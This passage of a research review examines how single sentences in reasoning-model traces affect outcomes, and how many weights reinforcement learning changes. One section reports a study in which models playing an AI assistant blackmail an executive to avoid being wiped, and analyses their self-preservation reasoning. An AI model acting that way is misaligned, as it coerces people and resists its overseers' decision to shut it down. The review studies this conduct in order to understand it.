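Receiver heads attended most to planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences, and very little to computation sentences. This matches the resampling results except for self-checking sentences, which had low counterfactual importance.

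Selecting the heads with the highest kurtosis will always yield some "receiver heads", in any model. *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026), a blog post, used the top 1% as its cut-off and so found receiver heads, mostly in the early layers, even in Gemma-3-4B-IT, an ordinary chat model. The post also notes that kurtosis depends on how the text is split into sentences and how many sentences it has.

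A sentence's position also affects its score, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. At each token, a head's attention weights add up to 1. Later in a trace, that attention is split among more earlier sentences, which lowers the scores of late sentences. But heads also attend more to recent text, which raises the scores of late sentences because all the sentences that follow them are close by. In a trace of 120 sentences, sentence 100 is at most 20 places from any sentence that follows it, while sentence 20 can be 100 places away.

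Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why these two effects should cancel out. Leaving out the nearest neighbours only partly deals with the second. They looked for signs that position invalidated their findings, found none, and made no further correction. But position could still explain part of any difference between sentence types, because the types tend to occur in different places, with problem setup at the start and self-checking mostly in the second half. Matching the types for position, as Cheng and colleagues did for their confidence vector, would help to settle this.

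### How well the methods agree

The third method blocks attention to a sentence to test whether it affects later ones, which high attention alone doesn't prove. For each sentence, Bogdan and colleagues stopped every head in every layer from attending to it, then measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed in each later sentence. Because the text stays the same, this picks up direct effects, whereas resampling also includes the effects of any later text that changes as a result. The drawback is that the model has to process text while unable to attend to one of its sentences, which is unlike anything in its training.

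In the trace about 66666, blocking sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck its 20, had a marked effect on sentence 43, which gives 19 as the new answer, and on sentence 66, which explains the conflict. The three methods tell a tidy story about this trace. Over all 20 traces, they agree only weakly:

| Methods compared | Average rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | .22 | .17 to .30 |
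| Attention suppression and resampling | .20 | .12 to .27 |
| The same, sentences fewer than five apart | .34 | .27 to .40 |
| Receiver-head attention and attention suppression | .19 | .10 to .28 |

The first comparison was positive in 18 of the 20 traces and the second in 19, so the relationship is real. But a correlation of .2 means that one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in another. Bogdan and colleagues reply that the methods measure partly different things and that resampling is noisy. Both points are fair, but they are also reasons not to substitute one method for another. The abstract's phrase "consistency across methods" overstates the agreement, and JeaniceK and colleagues wrongly describe the paper as reporting high correlations.

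All of these comparisons concern a sentence's effect on later sentences, so they don't test whether receiver heads pick out the sentences that decide the final answer. The legal project came closer to testing this, but it used average attention rather than receiver heads. The correlation between the attention a sentence received and its effect on the verdict was .23, and most of the anchors received less attention than the average sentence.

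### Does reasoning training create receiver heads?

Bogdan and colleagues suggest that focused attention may be a feature of reasoning models. They ran the distill's traces through base Qwen-14B and selected the base model's own 16 most focused heads for comparison. The most-attended sentences got 1.8 times as much attention in the distill as in the base model, and the least-attended sentences got less. The 8-billion-parameter Llama distill showed no such difference from its base model, so they call the conclusion "somewhat tenuous". Since the effect appeared in only one of the two models, there is little support for a general finding.

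They also tested whether the Qwen distill needs these heads by disabling them on 32 MATH problems, with 16 attempts at each. As a control, they disabled the same number of other heads in the same layers. With no heads disabled, the model scored 64.1%.

| Heads disabled, of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | No significant change | No significant change |
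| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The difference in the last row is statistically significant (p = .02), and it holds without the attempts that ran past the token limit. So receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than other heads. But disabling 512 control heads lowered the model's score by about 27 points, and disabling receiver heads instead lowered it by only another 10.

By that stage, the term "receiver heads" also covers more than a quarter of all the heads in the model, whereas the analysis of sentence types used just 16. Disabling 128 of the most focused heads made no clear difference, so it is hard to argue that the reasoning depends on a small, specialised set. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long traces may give the model enough chances to recover from the damage.

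### The repeat on the Llama distill

The same team repeated the resampling on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model in which Ward and colleagues had studied the backtracking vector. The repeat used the same ten questions, again with ten correct traces, ten incorrect traces and 100 rollouts per sentence.

| Result | Qwen distill, 14B | Llama distill, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and uncertainty have higher counterfactual importance than computation and fact retrieval | Yes | Yes |
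| Some heads focus on a few sentences | Yes | Yes |
| These heads favour planning, uncertainty and self-checking | Yes | Yes, though the gap looks smaller |
| These heads are more common in later layers | Yes | No |
| Attention is more focused than in the base model | Yes | No |
| Disabling these heads hurts more than disabling others | Yes, with 512 heads | Not tested |

The resampling result held up well, but the attention results were less consistent. For the Llama distill, the team averaged over the 64 most focused heads instead of 16 because that made the differences between sentence types more pronounced. Choosing the number of heads this way makes the result look stronger, although the differences they tested were all significant. JeaniceK and colleagues later did find the Llama distill's receiver heads mostly in its later layers (about 19 to 31) when it read legal cases. Where these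 heads appear may therefore depend on the text as well as the model.

Bogdan and colleagues conclude from the repeat that their method captures "fundamental properties of chain-of-thought reasoning". Two R1 distills can't show that much. Llama and Qwen had different pretraining and have different numbers of layers and heads, so the importance of planning and uncertainty sentences isn't specific to one base model. But both distills learned to write long traces from the same 800,000 examples. If R1 tended to choose its method in sentences like "Alternatively, maybe I can", both would have learned to do the same.

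The intervention has therefore replicated in a second base model, but the teacher, the type of training and the questions were the same. A model trained directly with reinforcement learning would be a harder test, and later studies have measured sentence importance in Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 itself and NVIDIA's Nemotron.

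## Sentence importance measured in Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron

The thought-anchor results come from two R1 distills solving competition mathematics problems. Later studies measured the importance of single steps in other models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none repeated the original experiment exactly. One changed the task along with the models, and another changed the measure, so differences from the original results aren't necessarily due to the models.

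### A blackmail scenario in four models

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues resampled traces from a scenario adapted from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm. Alex learns from its inbox that the firm will wipe it at 5 pm, and that Kyle, the chief technology officer in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios and found that models that normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail.

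Macar and colleagues used Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an updated R1), NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and a model printed as "qwen-32b". That name could be a misprint for QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B, or shorthand for the 32B Qwen distill of R1, and nothing in the paper shows which. The spelling is not reliable evidence, because the paper also misprints Nemotron Ultra's size as 235 billion parameters instead of 253 billion. Even without "qwen-32b", the study covers R1 and the largest Qwen3, both trained with reinforcement learning.

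For each model, the team took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six classes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also sorted the sentences into types designed for this scenario, such as planning, spotting leverage and self-preservation. None of the main types corresponds to uncertainty or computation, so only the planning part of the original finding could recur.

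By the original measure, which replaces a sentence once with one of a different meaning, it didn't. All the types had roughly similar importance.

Macar and colleagues suspected that the models were bringing back the ideas that the team had removed. If a model loses the sentence in which it plans to threaten Kyle, it may think of the same threat ten sentences later. They measured this persistence, which they call resilience, as follows:

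1. Resample the trace from the target sentence.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the target.
3. If the two are more similar than a set threshold, move to the new sentence and resample from there.
4. Stop when no close match appears, and count the rounds.

Self-preservation sentences, such as "My primary goal is survival", lasted only about one to four rounds and were the least resilient type in all four models. Sentences about plans and leverage were harder to remove.

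The stricter measure of importance uses only the rollouts in which the idea never returns:

importance++ = D_KL[p(A′ᵢ | no sentence from i onwards resembles Sᵢ) ‖ p(Aᵢ)]

Planning sentences now stood out. Self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. When two outcomes are common, two samples of 100 rollouts differ by about 0.01 on this scale by chance alone, so those scores are indistinguishable from no effect.

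The stricter measure also has a weakness, because it selects rollouts by what the model writes later. If the original sentence is a plan to threaten Kyle, the model will usually have done something else in rollouts that contain nothing similar. The selection itself then produces part of any large shift in outcomes.

The self-preservation result doesn't have this problem, since a model can blackmail Kyle without mentioning its own survival. But the prompt instructs the model to consider how its situation affects its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and that instruction remains when the team removes a sentence about survival. Macar and colleagues present this as a null finding, not as proof that self-preservation plays no part.

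### Why handwritten edits had less effect

Writing a replacement sentence by hand takes much less compute than resampling, and earlier studies often did so. Macar and colleagues compared the two approaches by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or a wish to pause. For off-policy edits, which the model would be unlikely to write at that point, they used sentences written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in a different context. For on-policy edits, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning.

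Off-policy edits barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. On-policy edits had much larger effects and, in some cases, eliminated it.

The team's explanation is that a sentence triggers error correction when it doesn't fit its context. In one trace, they inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" into a passage about Kyle's passcode, and the model continued with his keycard. The on-policy sentence "However, that's speculative" referred to the plan just before it, and the model switched to another plan. Sentences from the same model's other traces did no better than handwritten ones, so matching the model's style isn't enough.

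In the blackmail traces, the model ignored 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of on-policy ones. But it changed its plan at similar rates, after 64.7% of handwritten sentences and 67.4% of on-policy ones. Many handwritten edits must therefore have changed the next line or two but not the final decision, presumably because the model later returned to its earlier plan.

There may also be a selection effect. An on-policy expression of doubt can be sampled only where the model has some tendency to express doubt, so these edits may fall at points where it was already uncertain.

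The pattern partly reversed on MATH problems, where the model ignored only 9.2% of the handwritten sentences, compared with 32.3% of the on-policy ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Their warning about handwritten edits therefore applies mainly to decision-making and is a weaker objection to experiments like *s1*, which added "Wait" to traces about mathematics.

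### Traces without a decisive sentence

*Thought Branches* also includes an experiment on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen distill, the model in which Bogdan and colleagues first found thought anchors. The model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. The team chose 40 traces in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, pasted in increasingly long portions of each trace, and sampled 100 answers after each portion.

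The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. So the same model can have sharp turning points on a hard mathematics problem but move gradually towards an answer when a hint has biased its reasoning.

Most effects were also small when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job candidate. The team generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, continued each trace once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences into clusters. The largest effect they list was a 7.5-point rise in "yes" decisions after "But the question is whether he should be interviewed". Mentioning that a candidate was bilingual lowered the rate by 5.9 points. No cluster came close to deciding the outcome by itself, but these are averages, so some individual sentences may have mattered much more.

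### Importance as advantage

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) defines a step's importance as its advantage, and gives an example of two similar rechecks in one trace that had different effects. A reasoning model working on a geometry problem wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its eventual answer did not change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

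The advantage in GRPO compares a whole attempt with other attempts at the same question. Here it compares one step with what the model would do on average from the same point. If V(s) is the chance that a rollout from the partial trace s reaches the trace's own final answer, right or wrong, then the advantage of adding step a is

A(s, a) = V(s + a) − V(s)

Unlike KL divergence, this has a sign, and it ignores shifts among answers that nobody is asking about.

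Du and colleagues estimated V with 50 rollouts at each step. That is too few to compare neighbouring steps directly, because a single comparison can reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point change would take about 392 rollouts per step.

They got around this with change-point detection, which treats the values along a trace as flat stretches separated by jumps. Pooling the rollouts within a stretch of 25 steps gives 1,250 rollouts. They call a step consequential if the jump there has at least a 95% probability of exceeding 10 points and can be located at that one step. They split the rollouts in half and found that 97 to 99% of the labels from one half held up in the other. Labels from comparing each step with its neighbour held up only 10 to 36% of the time.

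The method favours sudden changes. In simulations where the value climbed steadily over five steps, the method labelled a single step as consequential 81% of the time. About 13% of the traces in thinking mode showed signs of such climbs, a higher share than among the other traces.

### How many steps matter in Qwen3

The study used three distilled Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. As *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* explains, an empty thinking block at the start of the response switches thinking off, so both modes use the same weights. Du and colleagues tested all three models with thinking off on six sets of mathematics problems. Because of the computation required, they tested only the 1.7B model with thinking on, using GSM8K and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and left out the 19% of responses with more than 600 steps.

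In the remaining 731 thinking-mode responses, they found about 620 consequential steps, fewer than one per response. This result, from a model that wasn't trained on R1's 800,000 examples, supports the idea that large, sudden changes are rare. But the count leaves out smaller changes and changes that couldn't be attributed to one step, so it doesn't show that a few steps account for most of the change.

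The routes to wrong answers suggest that a single step often doesn't determine the answer. In thinking mode, 59% of incorrect responses climbed gradually toward their final answer. Only 24% had a sudden climb, in which one step supplied at least half of the rise. With thinking off, sudden climbs were more common than gradual ones, at 48 to 56%.

Many traces had no turning point. The team called a step "high" if at least 32 of 50 rollouts from it reached the right answer, which is clearly more than half. The share of responses that were high at every step rose from 24% with thinking off to 61% with thinking on. Leaving out the longest responses probably inflated the 61%, but it would still be about 49% even if none of those responses had qualified.

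A rollout from the first step includes all the reasoning that the model goes on to write, so a high value there means that the model usually reasons its way to the right answer. It doesn't mean that the model already has the answer. Du and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that thinking helps by ensuring that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". Since the same weights do much worse without a reasoning trace, the reasoning presumably causes the improvement, even though no single step is decisive.

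They also note that a step can be logically necessary and still have zero advantage if the model would almost always work out the same thing anyway.

### Differences between models and between measures

In thinking mode, uncertainty management and active computation were most often the consequential steps in correct responses. Uncertainty management ranked first on both AIME sets, and computation ranked first on GSM8K. In wrong responses, the step that stated the final answer ranked first. With thinking off, uncertainty management and self-checking ranked highest in correct responses, and the rankings were fairly stable across models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on the harder sets.

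These results partly differ from those for the R1 distills. Uncertainty matters in both, but in Qwen3-1.7B planning doesn't rank highest, and computation, which scored low in the distills, ranks near the top.

| Study | Model | Task | Unit | Measure | Types that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues | R1 distills: Qwen 14B, Llama 8B | Competition mathematics | Sentence | Counterfactual importance | Planning, uncertainty |
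| JeaniceK and colleagues | R1 distill: Llama 70B | Invented criminal cases | Sentence | Counterfactual importance | Fact retrieval |
| *Thought Branches* | Qwen3-235B, R1-0528, Nemotron Ultra, "qwen-32b" | Blackmail scenario | Sentence | Counterfactual importance | Nearly uniform |
| *Thought Branches* | The same four | Blackmail scenario | Sentence | Stricter measure: the idea never returns | Planning |
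| *Thought Branches* | Qwen3-8B | Résumé screening | Cluster of similar sentences | Average change in "yes" rate | No fixed types; small effects |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking on | AIME, GSM8K | Paragraph | Advantage above 10 points | Uncertainty, computation (correct responses) |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B, thinking off | Six mathematics sets | Paragraph | Advantage above 10 points | Uncertainty, self-checking (correct responses) |

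The blackmail traces give the clearest evidence of how the choice of measure affects the results. With the same models, task and traces, planning sentences went from unremarkable to prominent when the measure changed. The same experiment gives the clearest evidence of how results compare across models. With the same task and measure, self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove in all four models.

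Comparing Qwen3-1.7B with the R1 distills is harder because the measure, the unit of text, the problems and the model size all differ. The mathematics of advantage helps a little. Let π be the chance that the model would write a given step anyway, Q its chance of reaching the answer with that step, and Q_other its average chance with any other step. Then V(s) = πQ + (1 − π)Q_other, and so

A = Q − V(s) = (1 − π)(Q − Q_other)

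The factor 1 − π shrinks the score of predictable steps. Suppose the model writes a certain calculation 90% of the time, and any other step would lower its chance by 50 points. The advantage is then only 5 points, below the threshold. Computations tend to be more predictable than plans, so this factor should push computation down the ranking and can't explain why it ranks so high in Qwen3-1.7B.

Arithmetic errors are a more likely explanation. The filter in counterfactual importance probably discards rollouts with a wrong product, but advantage includes them, so a correct calculation scores higher on advantage because it avoids a common mistake. A 1.7-billion-parameter model probably makes more of these mistakes than a 14-billion-parameter one, so both the measure and the model could contribute.

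*Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) also suggests that the results depend on how importance is measured. It scores a span of reasoning by how much the probability of the answer falls when that span is masked and the rest of the text stays in place. In experiments on three model families, calculation chains were 11 times as common among the critical spans as overall. Computation also ranked highest in the forced-answer test on the R1 distill, because the model had no chance to redo the missing work.

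*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast when stronger models take over a weaker model's incorrect partial trace. The stronger models often backtrack successfully if they can continue reasoning, but they often repeat the weaker model's mistake if they have to answer immediately.

Advantage requires only the share of rollouts that reach a given answer, so anyone with the existing rollouts from the R1 distills could calculate it without generating more text and settle part of the comparison. If computation sentences ranked highest there too, the measure would explain most of the difference, but if they stayed near the bottom, the model or the problems would be a better explanation.

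### Predicting importance from the text

If researchers could recognise important steps from their wording, they wouldn't need thousands of rollouts to find them. Du and colleagues asked four Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters to rate each step, given the question, the correct answer and the full response.

The metric for the ratings was PR-AUC, which is high when the steps rated most important are the consequential ones. Random ratings would score about 0.02 on responses written by Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, because only about 2% of the steps were consequential. Given the noise in the rollouts, even an excellent judge could reach only about 0.6. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 on the main test set.

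Training models specifically for this task helped, mostly on wrong responses. The better of these models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on wrong responses and 0.065 to 0.10 on correct ones. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55 to 60% were actually consequential in wrong responses, compared with 8 to 16% in correct ones. Wrong responses may be easier partly because the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot.

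Traces written in thinking mode were also hard to judge. The trained models scored 0.037 to 0.066, against a ceiling of about 0.3. Judges improved with size, from 0.021 for the smallest to 0.065 for the best, and the study didn't include any of the strongest current models. Still, judging depends on what the particular model that wrote the trace would have written otherwise, and the trace alone contains little information about that.

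The prompt can also change which steps matter. Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, to judge 100 real accounts of personal conflicts. 58% of its responses contained a consequential step, but only 15% did when they added to the prompt that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong. In one example, the model still weighed the arguments at length, although its answer was almost certain from the start.

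### Receiver heads outside the first study

Using attention to look for important sentences takes less compute, but few studies have tested receiver heads in other models. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria et al., 2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distill of R1 with Llama-3.2-3B, before and after training the Llama model on the distill's traces. Both models read the same 128 traces, and the study scored the sentences using each model's own receiver heads.

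The correlation between the two models' rankings of the sentences rose from 0.70 before the training to 0.78 after it on MATH problems, and from 0.67 to 0.71 on MMLU questions. Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's thought anchors.

The increase fits that conclusion, but the initial agreement is more striking. Llama-3.2-3B had never trained on these traces, yet its rankings already mostly agreed with the distill's. Within a single R1 distill, receiver-head attention correlated with resampling, a causal measure, at only about .2. Receiver heads in different models seem to agree with each other much better than with that measure in the same model. They may largely be responding to a simple feature of the text, such as a sentence's position, which Bogdan and colleagues had identified as a possible problem.

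Hartman and colleagues also use these scores to protect a model from imitation. They delete high-scoring sentences from its traces, and student models trained on the edited traces do worse. However, the method chooses sentences first by type, starting with uncertainty, planning and self-checking, and then by attention score. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the heads' scores identify the important sentences.

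*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a related kind of head in the middle layers of three R1 distills. As the model writes its answer, the attention of these heads moves along the trace, often ending near a "wait" or "alternatively", where the model has finished one solution and begins to check it. The paper selected the heads by how much they attend to the trace, not by whether they concentrate on a few sentences, so the result doesn't replicate receiver heads.

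Nobody appears to have published a test of receiver heads or sentence importance in gpt-oss or OLMo 3. The RL-Zero versions of OLMo 3 would be particularly useful to test because they had no SFT. If planning and uncertainty sentences had high counterfactual importance in these models too, imitation of R1 could not be the only explanation for the pattern.

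## How many weights reinforcement learning changes

The claim that reinforcement learning changes only a fraction of a model's weights is easier to test than the claims about backtracking and key sentences. It needs no prompts or rollouts, only the checkpoints from before and after a stage of training. The share of weights that are the same in both is the update sparsity:

update sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that changed) / (total number of weights)

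An update sparsity of 80% means that 80% of the weights have the same value after training as before. A weight that changes during training and later returns to its original value therefore counts as unchanged. Update sparsity is different from model sparsity, which means that most weights are zero.

### The original count

Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten pairs of public checkpoints, covering seven training algorithms, and found that 68.5 to 96.0% of the weights had not changed. In R1-Zero, 86.0% of the weights were the same as in DeepSeek-V3-Base. SFT changed far more weights, leaving only 6 to 15% unchanged in the pairs they checked, which came from the Tülu 3 and Eurus-2 model families.

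The 14% of weights that changed in R1-Zero amount to about 94 billion, more than the largest R1 distill has in total. Nearly every layer had a similar share of changed weights, and only the layer normalisation weights, which rescale the activations, stayed almost untouched. These results therefore don't support the idea that reinforcement learning builds a compact reasoning module.

The paper uses "reinforcement learning" broadly enough to include DPO and related preference methods, which six of its ten models used. Two of those six have the highest figures, 96.0% for a Eurus model and 95.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The four models that learned from their own scored attempts range from 68.5% to 86.0%, and R1-Zero is the only large reasoning model among them.

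### The R1 distills are not sparse

The R1 distills, which are used in much of the research on reasoning models, were trained only with SFT, and the one distill with a published figure does not show this sparsity. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that only 2.8% of the weights in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B are unchanged from the Qwen model it started from.

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, also measured how far training moves a model's weights, as a share of their overall size (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The weights moved by 12% in an R1 distill and by about 0.05 to 0.15% in the reinforcement learning stages.

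The sparsity appears when a distilled model is trained further with reinforcement learning. For example, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview was trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics with GRPO, and Zhu and colleagues found that this left 53.8% of the distilled model's weights unchanged. Comparing DeepScaleR with the original Qwen model would also include the changes from distillation and would presumably show dense changes again, so a sparsity figure is hard to interpret without knowing the starting checkpoint.

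### The same checkpoint, 54% or 77%

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, compared DeepScaleR with the same distill and reported that 77.4% of the weights were unchanged, meaning that reinforcement learning changed about 23%. Zhu's count was 46%, twice as many.

The two teams used different tests for whether a weight had changed. Wu and colleagues, like Mukherjee's team, treated a weight as unchanged if

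|new − old| ≤ 0.00001

Zhu and colleagues made the tolerance depend on the size of the weight:

|new − old| ≤ 0.001 × the larger of |new| and |old|

The difference matters because developers store most model weights in bf16, a 16-bit format. This format has only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of 2 and the next, so the gaps between values are smaller for smaller weights.

- **A weight near 0.001** lies between 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻⁹, where one step is 2⁻¹⁷, or about 0.0000076. If training moves the weight by one step, the fixed tolerance misses the change, because 0.0000076 is less than 0.00001. Zhu's tolerance at this size is about 0.000001, so it registers the change.
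- **A weight near 0.02** lies between 2⁻⁶ and 2⁻⁵, where one step is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012. Both tests register a change of one step.

The fixed tolerance can miss much larger relative changes in smaller weights. A weight near 0.0001 can change by 20 steps, almost a tenth of its value, and still count as unchanged.

Two different bf16 values always differ by more than 1/256 of the larger one, or about 0.4%, so applying Zhu's 0.1% tolerance is the same as checking whether the stored bits are identical. Zhu and colleagues warn that a fixed tolerance can be wrong in either direction, but when both checkpoints are already in bf16, it can only overstate the sparsity. Unchanged weights always pass the test, but so do weights whose changes were lost in rounding to bf16.

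Mukherjee and colleagues repeated most of their counts with tolerances as small as 0.00000001, which is almost a bit-for-bit comparison. The table combines some of those results with results for the models that both Wu's and Zhu's teams measured.

| Model after training | Method | Unchanged, fixed tolerance of 0.00001 | Unchanged, exact or nearly exact comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | GRPO | 77.4% | 53.8% |
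| DeepCoder 1.5B | GRPO | 70.3% | 45.5% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

GRPO, PPO and PRIME train on the model's own attempts, while KTO and DPO are preference methods. The choice of test makes almost no difference for DeepSeek Math but changes the result by 28 points for the Mistral model. Shiromani independently counted the weights that DPO left bit-identical in Tülu 3 8B and also got 76%, so the exact comparison seems reproducible.

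The choice of test may not explain the whole gap for DeepScaleR. In bf16, the fixed tolerance can miss changes only in weights smaller than about 0.002. To account for 24 points, almost a quarter of all weights would have to be that small and have changed. Eurus-2 started from a larger model in the same Qwen2.5-Math series as the distill, and the choice of test changed its result by less than 2 points. Small models may have more tiny weights, but neither team reports how the weight sizes are distributed. The teams may also have counted different sets of weights.

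Wu and colleagues also list 2.8% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, exactly Zhu's figure, despite using a looser test. It may not be a second measurement.

Mukherjee and colleagues did not recheck R1-Zero, so its 86% figure comes only from the fixed-tolerance comparison. An exact comparison could give a lower figure.

### Model size and length of training

Zhu and colleagues applied their bf16 test to a range of public models trained with RLVR:

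| Starting checkpoint | Model after RLVR | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 53.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Archer-Code | 52.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder | 45.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NVIDIA's ProRL, two versions | 38.4% and 36.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Polaris-7B | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Two separate models | 79.7% and 79.9% |
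| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | 91.7% |

The smallest models have the lowest figures and the largest has the highest, but the 14-billion-parameter model changed more than the 4-billion-parameter one. The training recipes differ too much for this table to show the effect of size alone.

Tülu 3 offers a closer comparison because its developers released two sizes from one project. Shiromani found that RLVR left 79% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter model. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a study of how models give in to misleading cues, found that it left 98.2% of the stored weights unchanged in the 70-billion-parameter model. But the study also reports that the larger model's weights moved 45 times less than the smaller model's, relative to the size of the weights. It tested whether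 behaviour changed between DPO and RLVR, and found a change in most comparisons but none at 70 billion parameters. The very high sparsity of the larger model's update may mostly mean that RLVR had little effect on it.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components, called experts, for each token. Experts that training left unchanged are unlikely to explain the 91.7%. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracked a later version of the model through ten successive updates during reinforcement learning, and each update changed at least one weight in about 98% of the experts' weight matrices.

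Longer training tends to change more weights. The ProRL models trained for more than 3,000 steps and left the smallest share of the distill's weights unchanged, but their training data also covered more subjects than DeepScaleR's, so the number of steps isn't the only difference. Checkpoints from a single run are better evidence. Mukherjee and colleagues followed Eurus-2 through 21 checkpoints and saw sparsity fall slowly and begin to level off at around 80%. In two other models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues saw sparsity fall during PPO training while accuracy went up and down, so a model can keep changing more of its weights without getting better.

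Some papers report sparsities above 99%, but these usually describe a single update instead of a whole training run. *SparseRL-Sync* found that about 99.4% of the bf16 weights stayed the same from one update to the next. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports about 99% per step for models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. These per-step figures can't be converted into a figure for the whole run, because many of the same weights change repeatedly. If each step changed an independently chosen random 0.6% of the weights, only about 5% would remain untouched after 500 steps. But by the tenth update in *SparseRL-Sync*, roughly three quarters of the weights that changed had already changed in earlier updates.

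### Dense reinforcement learning and sparse SFT

*On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed far fewer weights than SFT in experiments with one model, Qwen3-8B. SFT on mathematics left 8.1% of the weights unchanged, while RLVR starting from the resulting checkpoint left 77.2% unchanged. On-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own responses but learns from a teacher's token probabilities, left 51.6% unchanged.

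Public models don't always follow this pattern. Using the fixed tolerance, Wu and colleagues found that MiniMath, an SFT model built on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, kept 60.4% of its weights unchanged. A model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm, kept only 46.5% unchanged. An exact comparison could only lower these figures.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found exceptions. About 91% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's weights stayed the same after SFT on correct answers the model had written itself. Only 53.2% stayed the same in a Mistral model trained with ORPO, another preference method. That model appears in their table comparing tolerances but not in their main table, whose caption gives 68.5% as the minimum for all models.

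Mukherjee and colleagues also report that 7.7% of the weights in Zephyr, a chat model trained with DPO, were unchanged within a fixed tolerance, while Shiromani found that 26% were bit-identical. A tolerance can only raise the count of unchanged weights, so the two figures can't describe the same pair of checkpoints. Shiromani compared the final model with the SFT checkpoint just before DPO. Mukherjee and colleagues present Zephyr as a case of DPO without earlier SFT, so they may have compared it with the base model and counted the changes from SFT as well.

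These exceptions make update sparsity a poor test of how a model was trained. Sparsity of about 50% could come from SFT, a preference method, on-policy distillation or RLVR.

### Can the count be repeated in QwQ, Qwen3, gpt-oss and OLMo 3?

Outsiders can't count how many weights reinforcement learning changed in gpt-oss because no earlier checkpoint is public. For QwQ-32B, they can measure only the combined effect of SFT and reinforcement learning, and the SFT would probably make the changes look dense. Nobody appears to have published even this combined figure.

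The weight changes from Qwen's own RLVR stage, which only the two largest Qwen3 models had, also can't be measured without the intermediate checkpoints. The Qwen3 figures above all describe training that other teams added. The 91.7%, for example, comes from comparing Qwen's finished 30-billion-parameter model with a version another team trained further.

OLMo 3 is the exception, because Ettinger and colleagues released a checkpoint from every stage. Shiromani measured the 7-billion-parameter models by counting bit-identical weights:

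| Stage | Distance moved, relative to the size of the weights | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Think, SFT | 15.0% | 1% |
| Think, DPO | 0.038% | 79% |
| RL-Zero, general | 0.064% | 72% |
| Think, RLVR | 0.081% | 68% |
| Instruct, DPO | 0.088% | 67% |
| RL-Zero, mixed tasks | 0.090% | 67% |
| Instruct, RLVR | 0.108% | 61% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 0.127% | 58% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 0.138% | 55% |
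| RL-Zero, code | 0.151% | 53% |

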